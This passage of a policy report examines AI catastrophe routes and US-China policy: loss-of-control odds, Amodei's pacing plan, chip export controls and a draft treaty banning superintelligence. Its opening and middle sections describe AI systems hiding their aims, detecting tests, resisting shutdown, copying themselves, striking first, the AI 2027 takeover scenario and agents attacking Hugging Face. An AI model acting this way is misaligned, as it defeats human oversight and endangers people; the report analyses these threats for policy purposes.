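- Training rewards what a system does, whatever its reasons. A system that aims to help and one that has learned to look helpful may behave in the same way until conditions change.
- The most capable models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result.
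- A superintelligent system with the wrong aims would have reason to hide them and to prevent its makers from switching it off. It might copy itself across the internet, or persuade people to leave it running.

Suppose that one organisation develops all the world's advanced AI. It trains 20 generations of increasingly capable systems, and each has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that leads to loss of control. The chance of losing control at some point is then about 18%, slightly higher than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. If a race raised the chance to 5% for each generation, the total would be about 64%. In this example, ending the race would remove more than two thirds of the risk, but few people would knowingly accept the risk that remained.

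A lone developer could also stop early. If it trained only five generations, its total risk would be about 5%, and nobody would overtake it. It would still have reasons to continue, such as new medicines and great wealth, and it might become overconfident. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments and companies complacent, as they think decades without a nuclear war have done. The 1% is the hardest figure to defend, because nobody knows how often the tests would miss a fault. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's existence or that it poses none.

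Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover the right moral values for itself. Rendall and colleagues reply that this is contested, and that a system could recognise those values without acting on them. They also doubt that developers would aim for such values, since leaders are likely to want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

People and an AI could come into conflict even if there were only one developer and one government. People might fear that the AI was about to become too powerful to stop, while the AI predicted that people would shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would do better by cooperating. The dispute over sabotage involves the same logic of preventive war, but between rival states.

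Rivalry adds to these dangers by encouraging haste and secrecy and by making it harder for competitors to work together on safety research. It also increases the number of people whose judgment has to be right. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 40%. A 2020 count found 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. A settlement between the United States and China would not by itself stop projects in other countries.

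### How the routes join

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company finds evidence that its most capable AI is pursuing its own aims. A committee of company leaders and government officials narrowly votes to keep using it, because a Chinese project is only months behind. The AI designs a successor that is loyal to itself, and the successor makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. The two governments believe their AI systems have arranged a peace between them. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

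The two countries in this story do not fight a war, and nobody has to want one. The final step is loss of control, but the committee might have stopped if there had been no Chinese project. The story shows how military rivalry and loss of control could combine. It does not show how likely that is, because the date, the small American lead and the AI's hidden aims are all assumptions.

Rivalry could also help an AI that had already escaped. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that such a system might send copies of its code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. Without rival governments, it would have fewer places to go. A government might understand the danger and still accept the offer if it expected a rival to accept first.

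A third possibility is that a government mistakes an AI's unauthorised attack for one its rival ordered. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face, nine days after the main attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The agents had launched part of the attack through computers that another company's customer was renting, which would make it harder for a victim to trace.

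Suppose the victim had been a Chinese AI laboratory. Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to an American company while that company still had no idea what its agents were doing. The American government would have denied ordering the attack, but it would have said the same about a real covert operation. Under the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each side should expect covert sabotage and cyberattacks on its AI projects. The Chinese government would have had to decide whether the attack was an accident or the second or third rung of the doctrine's escalation ladder. Even a channel for reporting AI incidents, such as the one the two governments discussed in September 2026, would not have helped until the company noticed what had happened.

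Either better control of AI or better relations between the two countries would prevent a war that began this way.

The same overlap gives rivals a reason to help each other. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think that even competitors should share ways of keeping AI under control, although in the conquest version of the claim anything that improves a rival's AI programme is dangerous. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Unlike those devices, which do not make a warhead more powerful, a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make it a better weapon.

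### How experts divide the risk

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers who work on AI safety and governance to compare several routes to disaster. Of the 135 people they approached, 75 replied. The survey told them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been responsible. Three of the scenarios were forms of loss of control:

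- A single superintelligent system takes over.
- Many systems that seek influence gradually push people aside.
- Society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets instead of what people value.

The other scenarios were a war that AI had made worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else. The respondents disagreed widely about which scenarios were most likely, and most had little confidence in their own answers. The sample was probably biased towards loss of control, since many people go into AI safety research because they fear it. Generals or diplomats might have given war a larger share.

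A 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 AI researchers. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of them saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That suggests safety specialists are not the only ones concerned. But power-seeking AI might still fail to gain power, and the figure does not show how this danger compares with war. Both surveys took place before the attack on Hugging Face.

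Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about the final step of a disaster, so their survey would count the race ending of *AI 2027* as an AI takeover. Their results cannot show how many such takeovers respondents would have blamed on a race.

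## Amodei's proposal to slow down while staying ahead of China

On 12 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the head of Anthropic called on the whole AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the attack, which showed him what a large group of agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would fall short of a catastrophe as this report defines it.

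Amodei thinks that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one. The models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying them for these dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models have the faults that researchers need to understand. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the danger.

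Amodei also fears a Chinese lead in AI, which he calls a grave danger to the world in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He says Chinese projects would take risks with control that American companies are trying to avoid. If those projects kept control of their AI anyway, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. His plan therefore has to deal with both loss of control and conquest by China.

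The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law.
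3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei the same day, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. Under what Amodei calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

### How a lead buys time

Amodei says that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have", because Chinese projects will overtake them if they slow down by more than that lead (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

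Suppose that American developers working at full speed would reach some dangerous level of capability in 12 months, and that Chinese developers would reach it in 19. If the Americans take an extra six months, they arrive in month 18, one month ahead. If they take an extra year, they arrive in month 24, five months behind, whether they stop for a year or work at half speed for two. As long as the Chinese developers keep their pace, each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month.

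An extra year or two therefore requires a lead of more than a year or two, which the United States does not have. Anthropic has claimed that by acting against chip smuggling and the copying of American models, the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which is almost exactly the extra time Amodei wants. His plan to slow down depends on holding China back, and he wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". According to *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a Chinese newspaper report, he expects his measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

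The rule is strict because Amodei assumes that falling behind at all would be very dangerous. But if Fearon is right that AI will not let anyone disarm a nuclear power, the United States might lose money and influence during a few months of Chinese superiority without being exposed to conquest. It could then reasonably slow down by somewhat more than its lead.

### Chip export controls

A developer with more advanced chips can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more copies of the finished model. China cannot yet match the quality or quantity of these chips. The United States and its allies, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, dominate the supply chain for making them. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, says in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that hardware will be America's advantage "for the next several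 years" (*Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*). Export controls are useful until China can replace the products they restrict.

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres outside China.

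Some of this was already American policy in the autumn of 2026. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the Trump administration still banned sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but was willing to sell somewhat less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and had done little about smuggling through Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also rent the best American chips in data centres there. In June the government had hurriedly patched a loophole for overseas subsidiaries, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, but left open a gap involving foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

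Trump has reason to be careful, because China can restrict exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Under a 2025 truce, China kept exporting them in return for lower tariffs. American data centres also depend on Chinese components.

America's lead in computing power is the best evidence that the export controls work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the lead at about nine to one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The controls cannot explain all of this lead, since American companies also spend far more. Even under the controls, Beijing has discouraged purchases of the H200 to help its own chip industry, which suggests that it would accept a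 shortage now to need no American chips later.

America's lead over China is much smaller in models than in chips. In ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should put Chinese models about 13 months behind. According to the research group Epoch AI, they have been about seven months behind on average. The institute attributes most of the difference to distillation, or training on a better model's answers. Anthropic says Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, mainly for software engineering. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry calls the American accusations groundless and says many AI companies use distillation.

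Anthropic says new safeguards seem to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. If chips and distillation matter as much as these estimates imply, better chip controls alone would leave about half of the problem unsolved.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost in early 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made chip controls "even more existentially important". He may have been right, but he treats both Chinese weakness and Chinese success as reasons for controls, which makes it hard to say what would show that the controls had failed.

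### The sums

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Both were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows how a year's slowdown would change leads of different sizes if China kept its pace. Leads are measured in months of progress at the American speed before the slowdown.

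| American lead at the start | After a one-year halt | After a year at half speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months (UK institute, low) | 8 months behind | 2 months behind |
| 7 months (UK institute, high; Epoch AI's average) | 5 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| 9 months (ChinaTalk's estimate with unreleased models) | 3 months behind | 3 months ahead |
| 13 months (estimate if China could not distil) | 1 month ahead | 7 months ahead |
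| 24 months (the most Anthropic hopes for) | 12 months ahead | 18 months ahead |

On the British figures, a one-year halt would take the United States from leading China to trailing it by five to eight months. This is a good argument against a unilateral halt, but Amodei does not propose one. A year at half speed would take six months off the American lead instead of twelve, but it would also provide only six months of delay.

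The British test also measures a single skill, and China could be closer in some kinds of work and further behind in others. ChinaTalk thinks China has copied most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. That is also the skill that matters most for building better AI, so an average over many tests may overstate the American lead where it matters most. But American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven.

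The assumption that China would keep its pace is weaker still. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind. They distil American models, buy training data once it is cheap, and use methods that Americans have already shown to work. If the Americans stopped, there would soon be nothing new to copy. Suppose that Chinese developers relying on their own chips would be 13 months behind. After a one-year American halt, they would be about a month short of where the Americans had stopped. They would get further if they still benefited from what they had already copied.

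An American slowdown would delay Chinese developers only if they were still copying American models, so Amodei cannot count this delay and his campaign against distillation as separate gains. If the United States first prevented all copying, its lead might grow from 7 months to 13, but Chinese developers would then keep advancing on their own during a slowdown. A one-year halt would leave a lead of about a month whether or not copying had been prevented first.

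Slowing down by limiting chips might shorten the American lead less than one would expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. A rule that halved the computing power of American laboratories would therefore shorten their lead by about three months. Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the speed of research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. That would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good, so it could give up much of its advantage and still keep up.

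Parrack also doubts that going at full speed saves as much time as it seems to, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. His case would be weaker if China pooled its chips in one project while American chips remained divided among companies.

### Trump, Johnson and Cruz

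American politicians mostly responded that the danger was China winning the AI race. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Donald Trump, who called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing AI regulations into law would make the country "lose the race to China". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots."

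Amodei agrees with Trump and Cruz about the danger of a Chinese lead. His rule would let American companies slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and he would sell China fewer chips than Trump would. He disagrees with Cruz about control. Cruz's preference for American-made robots makes sense if robots obey whoever built them, but an American-made robot that had escaped control would be no safer for Americans than a Chinese one.

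The administration has also shown that it can stop a model when it wants to. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June, and it was offline by Friday, after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it, apparently over a flaw in its safeguards. Nobody in the government seems to have thought that this would make the United States lose the AI race to China.

Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks has used an estimate like Epoch's to argue for speed. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". Amodei thinks the country can use those months for safety. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks that anxiety about China drives the demand for a bigger lead, and that evidence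 of Chinese weakness does little to calm it. People who read that China is seven months behind in models point instead to its electricity, engineers or factories.

This is a serious problem for Amodei, because he doesn't name a number either. A lead only serves his purpose if someone is willing to use it up. After the United States had spent years and much diplomacy widening it, critics would accuse any president who slowed down of throwing it away.

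Other opponents think Amodei is protecting his own company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established developers could afford to comply with the rules he wants. It also says Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its outside evaluators, $1 billion over five years, which is a reason to ask how independent such evaluators will be. Amodei prefers regulation to a voluntary agreement because regulation would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. His motives do not affect the arithmetic, but a law that kept out new American competitors could reduce the lead over China that he wants to protect.

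### How much delay the plan would bring

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would include a speed limit. A company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would at first be perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait itself.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates how much the waiting periods would slow AI progress. If the longer period applied to every improved model from January 2027, as Lifland assumes, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to the rule throughout.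 Lifland stresses that these are the middle values of very wide ranges.

If he is roughly right, the United States could adopt the waiting period without losing a seven-month lead, even if China did nothing in return. Johnson's objection is weak against a rule of this size. A year earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had similarly found the effect of safety rules in general on the race to be so small that "even the sign is uncertain". But the waiting period would add much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September.

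Lifland thinks that even two years would not be enough, because developers need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Since no American lead is that long, he thinks they will probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

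The case for slowing down unilaterally depends on how long the safety research will take, which neither of them can prove. A country with a 13-month lead could manage without its rival's cooperation if the research takes a year, but no export control would provide enough time if it takes ten.

### Whether a bigger lead makes cooperation harder

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the paper that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown needed China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to hold China back. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.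 Yet in June Xi Jinping himself had warned of a "loss of control" of AI.

Amodei had already answered part of this criticism. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, but that a country well ahead could wait without falling behind. Anthropic also says a large lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. In his second essay, Amodei welcomed the two governments' agreement on a hotline for AI incidents but still opposed loosening export controls.

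The two-team model from 2013 partly supports Amodei's plan. In that model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity. If chip controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and the enmity stays at 0.5, the safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the quarrel over the controls also doubles the enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.3. Whether his plan makes the world safer depends on whether the lead or the enmity grows by a larger proportion, and he discusses only the lead.

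Amodei's language may affect cooperation with China as much as the chips do. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study was about public opinion, and governments often negotiate with states they have denounced. Still, an American president who has told voters for years that a Chinese lead would be a mortal danger will find it harder to persuade them to accept an agreement.

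A large lead could also frighten Beijing into acting. Bauschard says China might see it as a "closing window" and move against Taiwan or the American AI industry while it still could. Amodei's plan shares this danger of preventive war with Aschenbrenner's. But Chinese leaders would have more reason to trust American intentions if American companies had slowed down for a year or more, rather than the six months Aschenbrenner gives as an example.

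The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a state that is behind stops sprinting to catch up once it comes to fear a disaster more, but a shortage of chips does not stop it. The article criticizes Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. However, Amodei claims only that a shortage of chips would slow the sprint, which it would still do.

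Amodei says less about what happens when the Chinese projects catch up. If they are as careless as he fears, a seven-month lead means that a dangerous Chinese system appears seven months after a carefully built American one. He argues that well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build badly, but nobody has tested this against a superintelligence. Persuading Chinese developers to be careful would address the danger more directly. Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. This doesn't require the two countries to trust each other, but it gives neither a reason to slow down.

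## Agreements between rivals, from human control of weapons to a ban on superintelligence

To slow down for longer than its lead lasts, the United States would need China to slow down too. By early December 2026 the two governments had reached several agreements about AI, but none limits how fast either country may develop it.

### What the presidents agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to the Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). The agreement does not cover the advice behind that decision, so a president could approve an AI model's recommendation within five minutes without violating its terms.

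Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also valued the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science policy director, Michael Kratsios, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed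 to drift toward global governance".

The broadest promise came from a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails". The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems.

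Even if Bessent's account is complete, the two sides still have to decide which actions are "major" and what counts as involvement. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The American operation against the Chinese ship in spring 2026 would have satisfied Bessent's rule, because people made every decision.

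The dialogue could do more about loss of control. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests could make each country's AI safer, but a government would still be free to release a model that its tests showed to be dangerous.

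Bessent also said that the Shenzhen agreement would not affect the competition. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated the two leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. Beijing still extended its pause on export curbs for gallium and other critical minerals on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The two governments can evidently keep talking while they compete, but neither has offered to give up anything that would help it win.

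### How a ban would work

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require the United States and China to give up a great deal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the two countries lead a worldwide halt, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Their main reason is the risk of losing control of it. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be far more than governments accept from any other technology, and that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, misuse and concentrated power.

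Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of computing operations used in training:

- Below 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros), developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must hand over their code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
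- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Further training of models that already exist is illegal above 10²³.

Developers had already exceeded the main limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train a new one on that scale. States have agreed to such cuts before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and START I, signed in 1991, made the United States and the Soviet Union each phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads.

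To enforce the limits, the coalition would track chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a facility open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each government would submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and which probably could not sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear facilities although it is not a party to the nuclear treaty.

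The draft also forbids research that could lead to superintelligence or make the rules harder to verify. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and by one estimate the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. A fixed limit on computing would therefore allow better models each year. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, and want to exempt narrow uses of AI.

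An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would run the coalition. All its active decisions would require consensus, and either country could veto what the technical staff decided. Other countries could not outvote either power, but the Council also could not act against either one without that country's agreement. The draft therefore leaves each country free to gather its own intelligence about the other.

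Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, though the agreement they propose would preserve part of it. American companies could keep running the large models they already had, while Chinese developers could not legally train new ones to match. China would probably object, and might want to catch up before signing.

Tracking chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that without a ban, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom.

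### A ban in one country

The United States could also stop its own companies without waiting for China. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of their press release, the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. It can't oblige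 other countries to sign them.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates are for catching up with today's leading models, and it is unclear how much longer anyone would then need to reach superintelligence.

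A national ban would still be easier to enforce than the treaty, because a court can jail an American executive who breaks the law but cannot jail a country that breaks a treaty. The bill would end the race among American companies, which is responsible for an unknown part of the haste. It would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they copy American models. Someone who thinks China is not racing to superintelligence should find the bill attractive, whereas Aschenbrenner would see it as a surrender.

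Beijing would also have to believe that the American government was not continuing in secret. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would be easier to check from abroad because satellites can detect data centre construction. It would not affect existing data centres.

The bill to ban superintelligence was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Republicans' defeat in the November midterm elections may have improved its chances, but its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and Trump could veto it.

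### Whether inspectors would catch a cheat in time

A treaty between rivals has to make cheating detectable before the cheat can benefit from it. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep without declaring them, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table extends this calculation by Scher and colleagues to larger hidden stocks of chips. The last column is for a training run a hundred times the legal limit, which is only an example because nobody knows how large a run superintelligence would require.

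| Hidden H100 chips | Cost at 2025 prices | How easy they are to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $3 million | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | Probably fairly easy | About a day | 4 months |
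| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A state could easily cheat a little. With a thousand chips, which would cost less than a fighter jet, it could exceed the legal training limit in less than two weeks. But it would gain only a model roughly like those of 2025. A much larger training run would take either years, during which an employee might inform the inspectors, or so many chips that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find them.

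However, the table is based on 2025 methods. If the computing needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, it will reach a hundredth of its current level in a little over four years. The thousand hidden chips could then do in 12 days what would take them three years now. A single discovery can also bring several years' progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at that rate.

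The treaty therefore depends on its ban on research, which is the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues hope that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can keep track of the people able to do such research, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. In a democracy, some of them would talk to journalists. But a government that wanted to cheat could keep a few hundred of its own scientists quiet, and they might need little equipment until the final training run.

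Successful arms control has mostly restricted things that the other side could count or detect. The test ban of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. START I limited missiles and bombers, and the two sides made hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. A chip register would resemble START I because chips can be counted, but a ban on ideas would be harder to verify, as the biological convention was.

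AI that can do research makes this harder. The draft allows people to keep using existing models, and a government could set thousands of copies to work on better training methods. Scher and colleagues say the world should stop before such models exist, because controlling how people use a model requires more invasive measures than controlling its training. Amodei's account of AI helping to build its successors suggests the chance to do so was already passing in September 2026. A treaty signed in 2027 might need inspectors to check how every large data centre was using its models, as well as what it was training.

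The draft partly answers Vaynman and Volpe's objection about exposing commercial and military secrets. Legal training runs would be small and use only approved methods, so inspectors would learn little new, and they could not take data away. Military secrets are a harder problem because some of those data centres would be doing military work, and the Pentagon would not want Chinese inspectors near computers that analyse intelligence about China. Scher and colleagues think that chips with tamper-proof monitoring could eventually reduce the need for visits, but expect reliable versions to take two to five years.

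### States that refuse or leave

The coalition would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to any state that refused to join. It could also impose economic sanctions and visa bans, and offer members security guarantees and access to computing power. This pressure could be very effective at first, because only a few countries can make the equipment.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, shows what such pressure can achieve. IAEA inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, and the treaty probably kept many countries from building a bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Four failures in more than half a century is a respectable record for a treaty on nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think a single failure with superintelligence could kill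 everyone.

States have also left arms treaties openly, which better inspections would not have prevented. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2019 it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia of cheating.

Leaving an AI agreement could be much more dangerous than leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because other governments could have less time to respond. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006, which gave them more than three years. A country that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. It would need further research and training to reach superintelligence, but sanctions might not stop it in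 time because they take months or years to hurt an economy.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling them because it would also end the useful work that existing AI does. Instead, they propose collecting the chips in a limited number of places, where other countries could watch them and, if necessary, disable them.

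### Enforcement by force

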